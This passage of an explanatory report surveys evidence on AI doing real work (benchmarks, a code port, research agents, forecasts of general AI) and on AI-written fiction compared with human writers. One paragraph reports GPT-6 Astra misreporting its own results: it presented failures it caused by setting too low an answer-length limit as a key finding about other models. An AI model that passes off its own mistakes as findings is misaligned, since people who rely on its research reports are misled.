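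A model that meets 65% of a task's requirements can save time if someone fixes the rest, but it cannot replace that person. Once it meets them all, people can quickly start giving it the task. Hong and colleagues had to drop a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried these two newer models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard for employees. OpenAI, however, promises "a new standard for professional work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

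Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect higher scores on these tests to go with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a perfect score would not show that an AI can turn a client's problem into a brief, because somebody has already done that.

### Two research questions and half a million lines of code

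Two jobs from July 2026 show how much the result depends on what can check the work along the way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not remember the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions turned out much the same.

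The other job was to port Bun, a program developers use to run JavaScript outside a web browser. Porting here means rewriting a program in a different programming language without changing what it does. A model directed by one engineer ported 535,496 lines of Bun's code in 11 days.

The port was far bigger, but the model had a lot of help from Bun's existing test suite, a collection of small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. If the new code handles a file name wrongly, a test fails within seconds and shows what went wrong. The model can try again as often as needed, much as AlphaEvolve does with its evaluator, and nobody has to read the failed attempts.

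A research question has no such tests. In Epoch's trial, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code ran as written and would have passed a test suite, so only someone who asked why so many answers were missing would have found the mistake.

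The tests explain much of the difference between the two jobs, but probably not all of it. The old code also specified what every function should do, and people had made the design decisions years before. The research agents had to decide which experiments were worth running and interpret the results. Researchers could separate these effects by asking a model to port a similar program with the tests hidden. If it did nearly as well, the old code would have helped more than the tests.

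Neither job is a perfect test. Authors who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to please, and two questions are a small sample. A test suite checks only what somebody thought to test, so a port can pass every test and still fail for a user who does something unusual. But the agents in the research study also succeeded at the part of the job where they could check their work by computer, and failed at the part that needed a researcher's judgement.

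### More code, but not as much more software

If AI speeds up only some parts of a job, the amount of finished work should grow less than the output of those parts. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found this among programmers, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

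A simple calculation shows how both figures can be true. An increase of 180% means that programmers write code 2.8 times as fast. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest, such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and fixing problems, takes as long as before. The time for one release falls to

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so a team can make about 30% more releases. Even if the coding took no time at all, the increase would be only 56%. The 36% is an invented figure chosen to fit, and some of the extra code may simply have been unnecessary.

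The downloads suggest that demand for new software is also limited. A program that nobody installs adds little to the economy, however quickly someone wrote it.

Freelancers may see AI's effect in what clients ask for before they see it in the number of jobs. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit if freelancers and AI work well together, but the finding is still plausible because somebody has to find and fix the faults in work that is two thirds right.

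### When could AI do nearly all of it?

Forecasts of general AI differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among "superforecasters", the people with the best forecasting records.

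The word "assuming" makes this forecast conditional. If we treat the experts' two medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%.

The word "every" matters even more, because an AI that outdid nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would not qualify if it still made amateurish animations. An agent that scored 100% on the Remote Labor Index might not qualify either, because the index leaves out jobs that involve dealing with clients or working in a team. So even if the late dates are right, AI could do a great deal of paid work much sooner. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

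The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower milestones, such as an automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire programming staff of an AI company. The group relies heavily on measurements of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, writing for the project, estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it would grow six to eight times as long each year.

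How long a task takes a person is a reasonable basis for forecasts about programming, where longer tasks tend to be harder for AI, but a poor one for forecasts about freelance work in general. In the Remote Labor Index, the time a project takes a person does not predict whether an agent will fail at it, so an agent that can program for a month without help may still be unable to transcribe a song.

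Forecasters can also start from a job they know well. Hong and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which their colleague Anson Ho tried to automate his own work as a researcher. AI failed every task he set it, and he made the cautious prediction that it would pass at least one of them by the end of the decade.

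## Fiction written by AI, judged against human writers

A short story usually has no brief to meet, so researchers who test AI fiction mostly show readers two passages, without saying who wrote them, and ask which is better. In one large experiment, trained writers strongly preferred passages by other trained writers to a language model's. After the model was trained on a single author's books, they slightly preferred its imitations of that author to the human writers' passages. But the passages were short, and AI stories are much more alike than stories by different people.

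### Three kinds of creativity

The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who died in 2025, distinguished three ways of producing a creative idea:

- Combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. In "A Valediction: Forbidding Mourning", John Donne compares two parted lovers to the legs of a pair of compasses, one of which leans after the other as it travels.
- Exploring a style, which means finding out what its existing rules allow. Agatha Christie worked within the conventions of the detective story and still found new solutions, such as the one in *Murder on the Orient Express*.
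- Transforming a style by changing one of its rules. In *Leaves of Grass* (1855), Walt Whitman largely gave up regular metre and rhyme, so he could write poems that the old rules excluded.

By the usual test, a creative work must be both new and valuable, which rules out a page of random words and a copy of a Christie novel. A work can also be stronger in one quality than the other. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026), readers rated twelve AI stories of about 400 words and found the surreal ones the most novel but the melancholic ones the most moving. Asking readers only which text is better therefore gives little information about which is more original.

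### Imitating fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 human writers with three language models from 2024: GPT-4o (then the model behind ChatGPT), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nearly all the writers had taken or were taking a Master of Fine Arts, the usual advanced degree for American writers, at programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. Several have since signed contracts with major publishers.

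The task was to imitate one of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Kazuo Ishiguro. The writers and the models got the same instructions, which contained twenty excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of another passage by the author. They had to write their own version of that passage in up to 450 words.

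One of the passages was the end of Ottessa Moshfegh's novel *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*. The narrator watches a recording of the attack on the World Trade Center and sees a falling woman who looks like her missing friend Reva. All three human imitations mention the new video recorder and a honeymoon in Barbados because the writers worked from a summary of the original.

In a second round, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors and made a separate model for each:

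1. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o described what happened in each excerpt.
3. The new model learned to turn each description back into the author's own words.

The model's training therefore matched the test task almost exactly, though it never included the test passage. GPT-4o then corrected mistakes and awkward phrases in the output. The team also generated a new passage if the first left out part of the summary or copied the author's wording. A human writer could benefit from an editor too, so this clean-up may have given the AI passages a small advantage.

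Each judge saw a human passage and an AI passage in random order. To judge quality, they chose the better-written one. To judge style, they also read the original and chose the closer imitation. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers recruited online.

### What the judges preferred

Chakrabarty and colleagues reported the results as odds ratios. Suppose 100 judges compare two passages and 75 of them choose the AI's. The odds of choosing the AI passage are 75 to 25, or 3, and the odds of choosing the human one are 25 to 75, or 1/3. Dividing 3 by 1/3 gives an odds ratio of 9. If p is the share of judges who choose the AI passage, then

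odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

A ratio of 1 is an even split, and a ratio below 1 means judges preferred the human passage. Squaring exaggerates preferences. In the example, the odds ratio is 9, but judges chose the AI passage only three times as often as the human one.

Revista Bula's Portuguese report *ChatGPT aprendeu a imitar Haruki Murakami, Salman Rushdie e Kazuo Ishiguro* gives the estimated percentages for ChatGPT. They don't convert exactly into the first column of odds ratios below, which covers all three models.

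| Judges and question | Odds ratio, instructions only | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | ChatGPT chosen, instructions only | ChatGPT chosen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 19.3% | 57.8% |
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 32% | 74.1% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 62.1% | 69.9% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 52.5% | 80.3% |

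Fine-tuning changed the trained writers' preference on both style and quality. The result is clear for style, but the 95% confidence interval for quality runs from about 52% to 63%, so their preference for the quality of the AI passages may have been very slight.

The general readers preferred the AI's prose even before fine-tuning, but they hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.12 on the quality of the fine-tuned passages, compared with 0.67 for the trained writers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that general readers praised passages for flowing well and being easy to follow, while the trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the imagery and the characters' inner lives.

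Fine-tuning seems to have helped by removing habits, such as clichés, that made the models' writing recognisable as AI. Junot Díaz mixes Spanish, slang and jokes, but before fine-tuning, Gemini imitated him in oddly poetic prose. All three trained judges who compared its version with a human writer's preferred the human one. The fine-tuned model used the slang, and they preferred its version. A program that detects AI writing identified 97% of the passages that models wrote from instructions alone, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

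The second round collected 4,320 judgements but tested only 30 AI passages, one from each fine-tuned model. For 28 of them, more than half of the judgements on quality favoured the AI, so the overall preference did not depend on a few passages. This is stronger evidence about general readers than about the trained writers, who made only 9 of the 72 judgements on each author's passage. The team asked about style and quality separately, and the answers could differ. Judges thought the AI imitation of Ishiguro was closer to his style 94% of the time, but better written only 49% of the time.

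### What a short imitation leaves out

The experiment tested exploration, in Boden's sense, within styles that other people had created. The models and the human writers only had to choose the wording, because the summary already specified the characters, the plot and the narrator. An author starting a novel has to decide those too.

Imitation may also have put the human writers at a disadvantage. American writing programmes encourage students to find their own voice, which this task required the writers to suppress. Writers who did not already know the author's books had only twenty excerpts to work from, while the fine-tuned model had trained on the author's complete works. The team set no deadline, but Revista Bula reports that one writer said she had been short of time and had treated the task as paid work. The judges did not compare the imitations with the originals for quality, so the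 result does not mean that AI writes as well as Ishiguro.

A quiz in *The New York Times* in March 2026 avoided some of these problems, because the AI did not have to imitate a particular author. More than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. Cobb County Courier's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* says the human writers included Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin. But the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that Claude chose the human passages and that not all of them were especially good. FlowingData (2026) adds that passages this short don't need to stay coherent for long, and expects people to do better at greater length.

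### Complete stories and novels

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University took three complete short stories from literary journals and had ChatGPT write three similar ones, according to The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine*. More than 1,600 people each read one story, and the AI stories got higher ratings for quality and for how absorbing they were. Other people read one story of each kind and tried to pick out the human one. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that they did about as well as guessing, although people who knew AI systems well did noticeably better.

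More readers could not make up for having only six stories. Literary journals often publish demanding work, which general readers may find less absorbing than stories with simple plots, so a comparison with popular short stories might have turned out differently.

Evidence about longer fiction is much weaker. *StoryScope* (2026) compared 10,272 human stories, averaging about 6,400 words, with AI stories written to similar target lengths. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged slightly more than that, while the other three models averaged about half as much. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) found that the AI stories over-explained their themes and favoured tidy plots with a single thread. These measurements of the texts do not show which stories readers would have preferred.

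In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), people read long AI stories and gave the best system an average of 84.5 out of 100. But they compared it only with other AI systems, so the score can't show how it would have done against a human author. An AI judge scored the stories almost six points higher than the readers did on average, and its scores agreed with theirs least on style and creativity.

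In *I asked AI to write a novel. It's not so bad*, Corn (2026) gave Claude a paragraph about a struggling writer whose secretly AI-written novel becomes a bestseller. Claude produced fifteen chapters within minutes, and Corn judged the result "not so bad". He had supplied the plot and knew that Claude had written the book, so this is one journalist's opinion rather than a test.

Literary prizes could provide a better test, since the judges read human entries alongside any AI ones without knowing which are which. In 2026, readers claimed that AI had written three of the five winning entries for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and a detection program also classified the three as AI-written. Digital Trends reports that the prize's publisher ran its own check and got an inconclusive result. If the readers were right, AI stories won against human competition, but the wins can't count as evidence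 of that while the authorship is uncertain.

### Better stories, but more alike

Comparing two passages cannot show whether the same model would give a thousand other people nearly the same story. Doshi and Hauser (2024) noticed this problem early, in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They let some writers get ideas for a short story from a language model, while others worked alone. The final data covered 293 stories evaluated by 600 people, who found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But these stories were also more similar to one another.

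Doshi and Hauser pointed out that each writer gains by using AI, but if all writers use it, readers get less variety. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* describes their concern that praise for AI-assisted stories would encourage writers to use AI more.

Newer models have not solved the problem. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote two stories for each of 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories. The human stories were popular answers to the same prompts, each 200 to 300 words long.

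Judges read a reference story and two others written from the same prompt, then decided which of the two had a plot more similar to the reference. When the reference was an AI story, they chose a story by a different model over a human story 91% of the time. When the reference was a human story, they still chose an AI story over another human story 73% of the time, though in only 11 comparisons. A much larger set of comparisons by software showed the same pattern.

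The second result makes sense if AI stories are close to the average of the human ones. Human stories are spread out like houses in a round town, while the models' stories are crowded around the centre. Even if nobody lives at the centre, it is closer to most houses than a randomly chosen house is.

Each model wrote two stories for each prompt, while the human stories came from different people. This could explain why two stories by the same model are alike, since a single human author might repeat herself too, but it doesn't explain why stories by different companies' models resemble one another so closely.

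To get more varied stories, the team also showed the models all the earlier AI stories and asked for something as different as possible, but the new stories were still much more similar to other AI stories than to human ones. In one family of smaller models, the team raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. This increased variety only in a version that had not yet been trained on people's preferences.

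*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found similar repetition in the details. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI wrote 20,000 stories, and 88.3% of them contained at least one of the same 11 words, which included character names, places and professions. The repetition doesn't seem to come from overuse of these words in the training data. One of the models has public training data, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its later training, about 4%, contained any of the 11 words. The researchers speculate that training models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content pushes them towards a few safe choices.

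Chinese models have a similar weakness. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), several of them continued the same openings from novels, and they produced very similar plots in which a hero sets out, defeats the enemy and triumphs.

Not every study finds that AI writing lacks variety. Thennal D K and Hatzel cite two from 2025 in which later training made models' output more novel or diverse. Some of the disagreement probably comes from researchers measuring different things. A program that counts unusual sequences of words can give a high score to a story with a familiar plot.

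Human writing is also becoming harder to collect for comparison. For *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), researchers recorded participants' typing and excluded stories that had appeared all at once. They also excluded several unrequested stories about a dragon and a world without pain, because different participants had submitted the same tale, probably taken from an outside source.

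Repetition is a bigger problem in fiction than in engineering. The agents that designed machine-learning methods also reused many published ideas, but a good design is just as useful the second time. Readers get less from a story about Elias in his lighthouse if they have already read one.

These findings are compatible with the blind tests, which mostly measure value rather than the part of novelty measured here. Fine-tuning models on different authors might make AI fiction more varied, since thirty such models would differ at least in style. Chakrabarty and colleagues could not test this because they had only one passage per model. A better test would be to have each fine-tuned model write a hundred stories from its own ideas, then compare the plots.

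### Can listeners recognise AI music?

*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) found a similar result for music. Listeners heard one AI song and one human song and tried to tell which was which. They did no better than guessing when the songs were paired at random, but they did better when the two songs were very similar. A plausible reason is that small clues, such as synthetic-sounding vocals, are easier to notice when the genre and mood are the same. Whether people can recognise AI work therefore depends partly on how researchers choose the pairs.

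Preference and emotional effect can differ too. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 152 people heard four one-minute instrumental clips, each meant to be calming or invigorating. They tended to find the human music better at producing the intended emotion, but tended to prefer the AI music.

### Does art need experience or intention?

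Many people would say that none of this makes AI an artist. Unlike Lovelace's objection, which was about where a machine's ideas come from, theirs is about whether the writer has felt what the words express. In *What Is Art?* (1897), Leo Tolstoy argued that an artist passes on feelings he has lived through. A language model has not lost a friend, so on this view its passage about Reva only looks like grief.

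The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *The New Yorker* in 2024 that a novelist makes thousands of choices, while someone who types a short prompt makes very few and leaves the rest to the model. He also thinks that a model does not mean anything by its words, because it has no wish to communicate.

The usual reply is that we can judge a work apart from its maker. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), the critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that a poem should not be judged by its author's intention. Nobody knows who wrote *Beowulf*, and people still admire it. Authors also write well about things they have not experienced. Stephen Crane had never seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*, though he had presumably felt fear.

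This reply works better for some books than for others. Binjamin Wilkomirski's *Fragments* (1995) won praise as a memoir of a childhood in Nazi camps, until investigators found that he had invented it. Readers could no longer take the same text as a survivor's testimony. They don't expect testimony from a detective story, so it would lose less of its value if its author turned out to be a machine.

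One version of the objection is that writing without experience behind it will be noticeably worse. Based on the blind tests, that now looks false for short passages. But the models had learned from people who had experiences, and the summary of the scene about Reva came from Moshfegh's own novel, so the tests do not show that good fiction could exist if nobody had ever lived through anything.

They provide even less evidence about intention, because people made so many of the choices. Claude had much more freedom with Corn. It invented a daughter, Sophie, who suggests that her father write about what happened, and it explained why it had added her. Adding her was a choice in the ordinary sense, and it affects the plot. Researchers can count such choices in an experiment, but whether they amount to intention depends on what we mean by the word.

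Experiments with labels can show whether readers care who wrote a story. Sears and Weisberg told readers that a person or an AI had written each story, sometimes falsely. Readers rated stories labelled as human more highly, including those ChatGPT had written. They were evidently responding to what they believed about the author, since a false label adds no human experience to an AI story.

*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable penalty for an AI label. Readers rated stories 4.72 on average when they were labeled as written by a human and 4.52 when they were labeled as written by an AI. But the study had only about 250 readers, split into three groups. If the groups were about equal in size, the true penalty could be as large as 0.6 points or there could be none, so the result does not contradict the larger study.

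Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained writers after telling them that they had sometimes preferred the AI's work. Some began to doubt their own judgement, and many said that the process and intention behind writing matter more than the quality of the prose. They said this after learning the results, but that does not necessarily make it an excuse, because people often find out what they value only when they have to choose. A blind test cannot show that these writers are wrong, because it leaves out the information they say matters to them.
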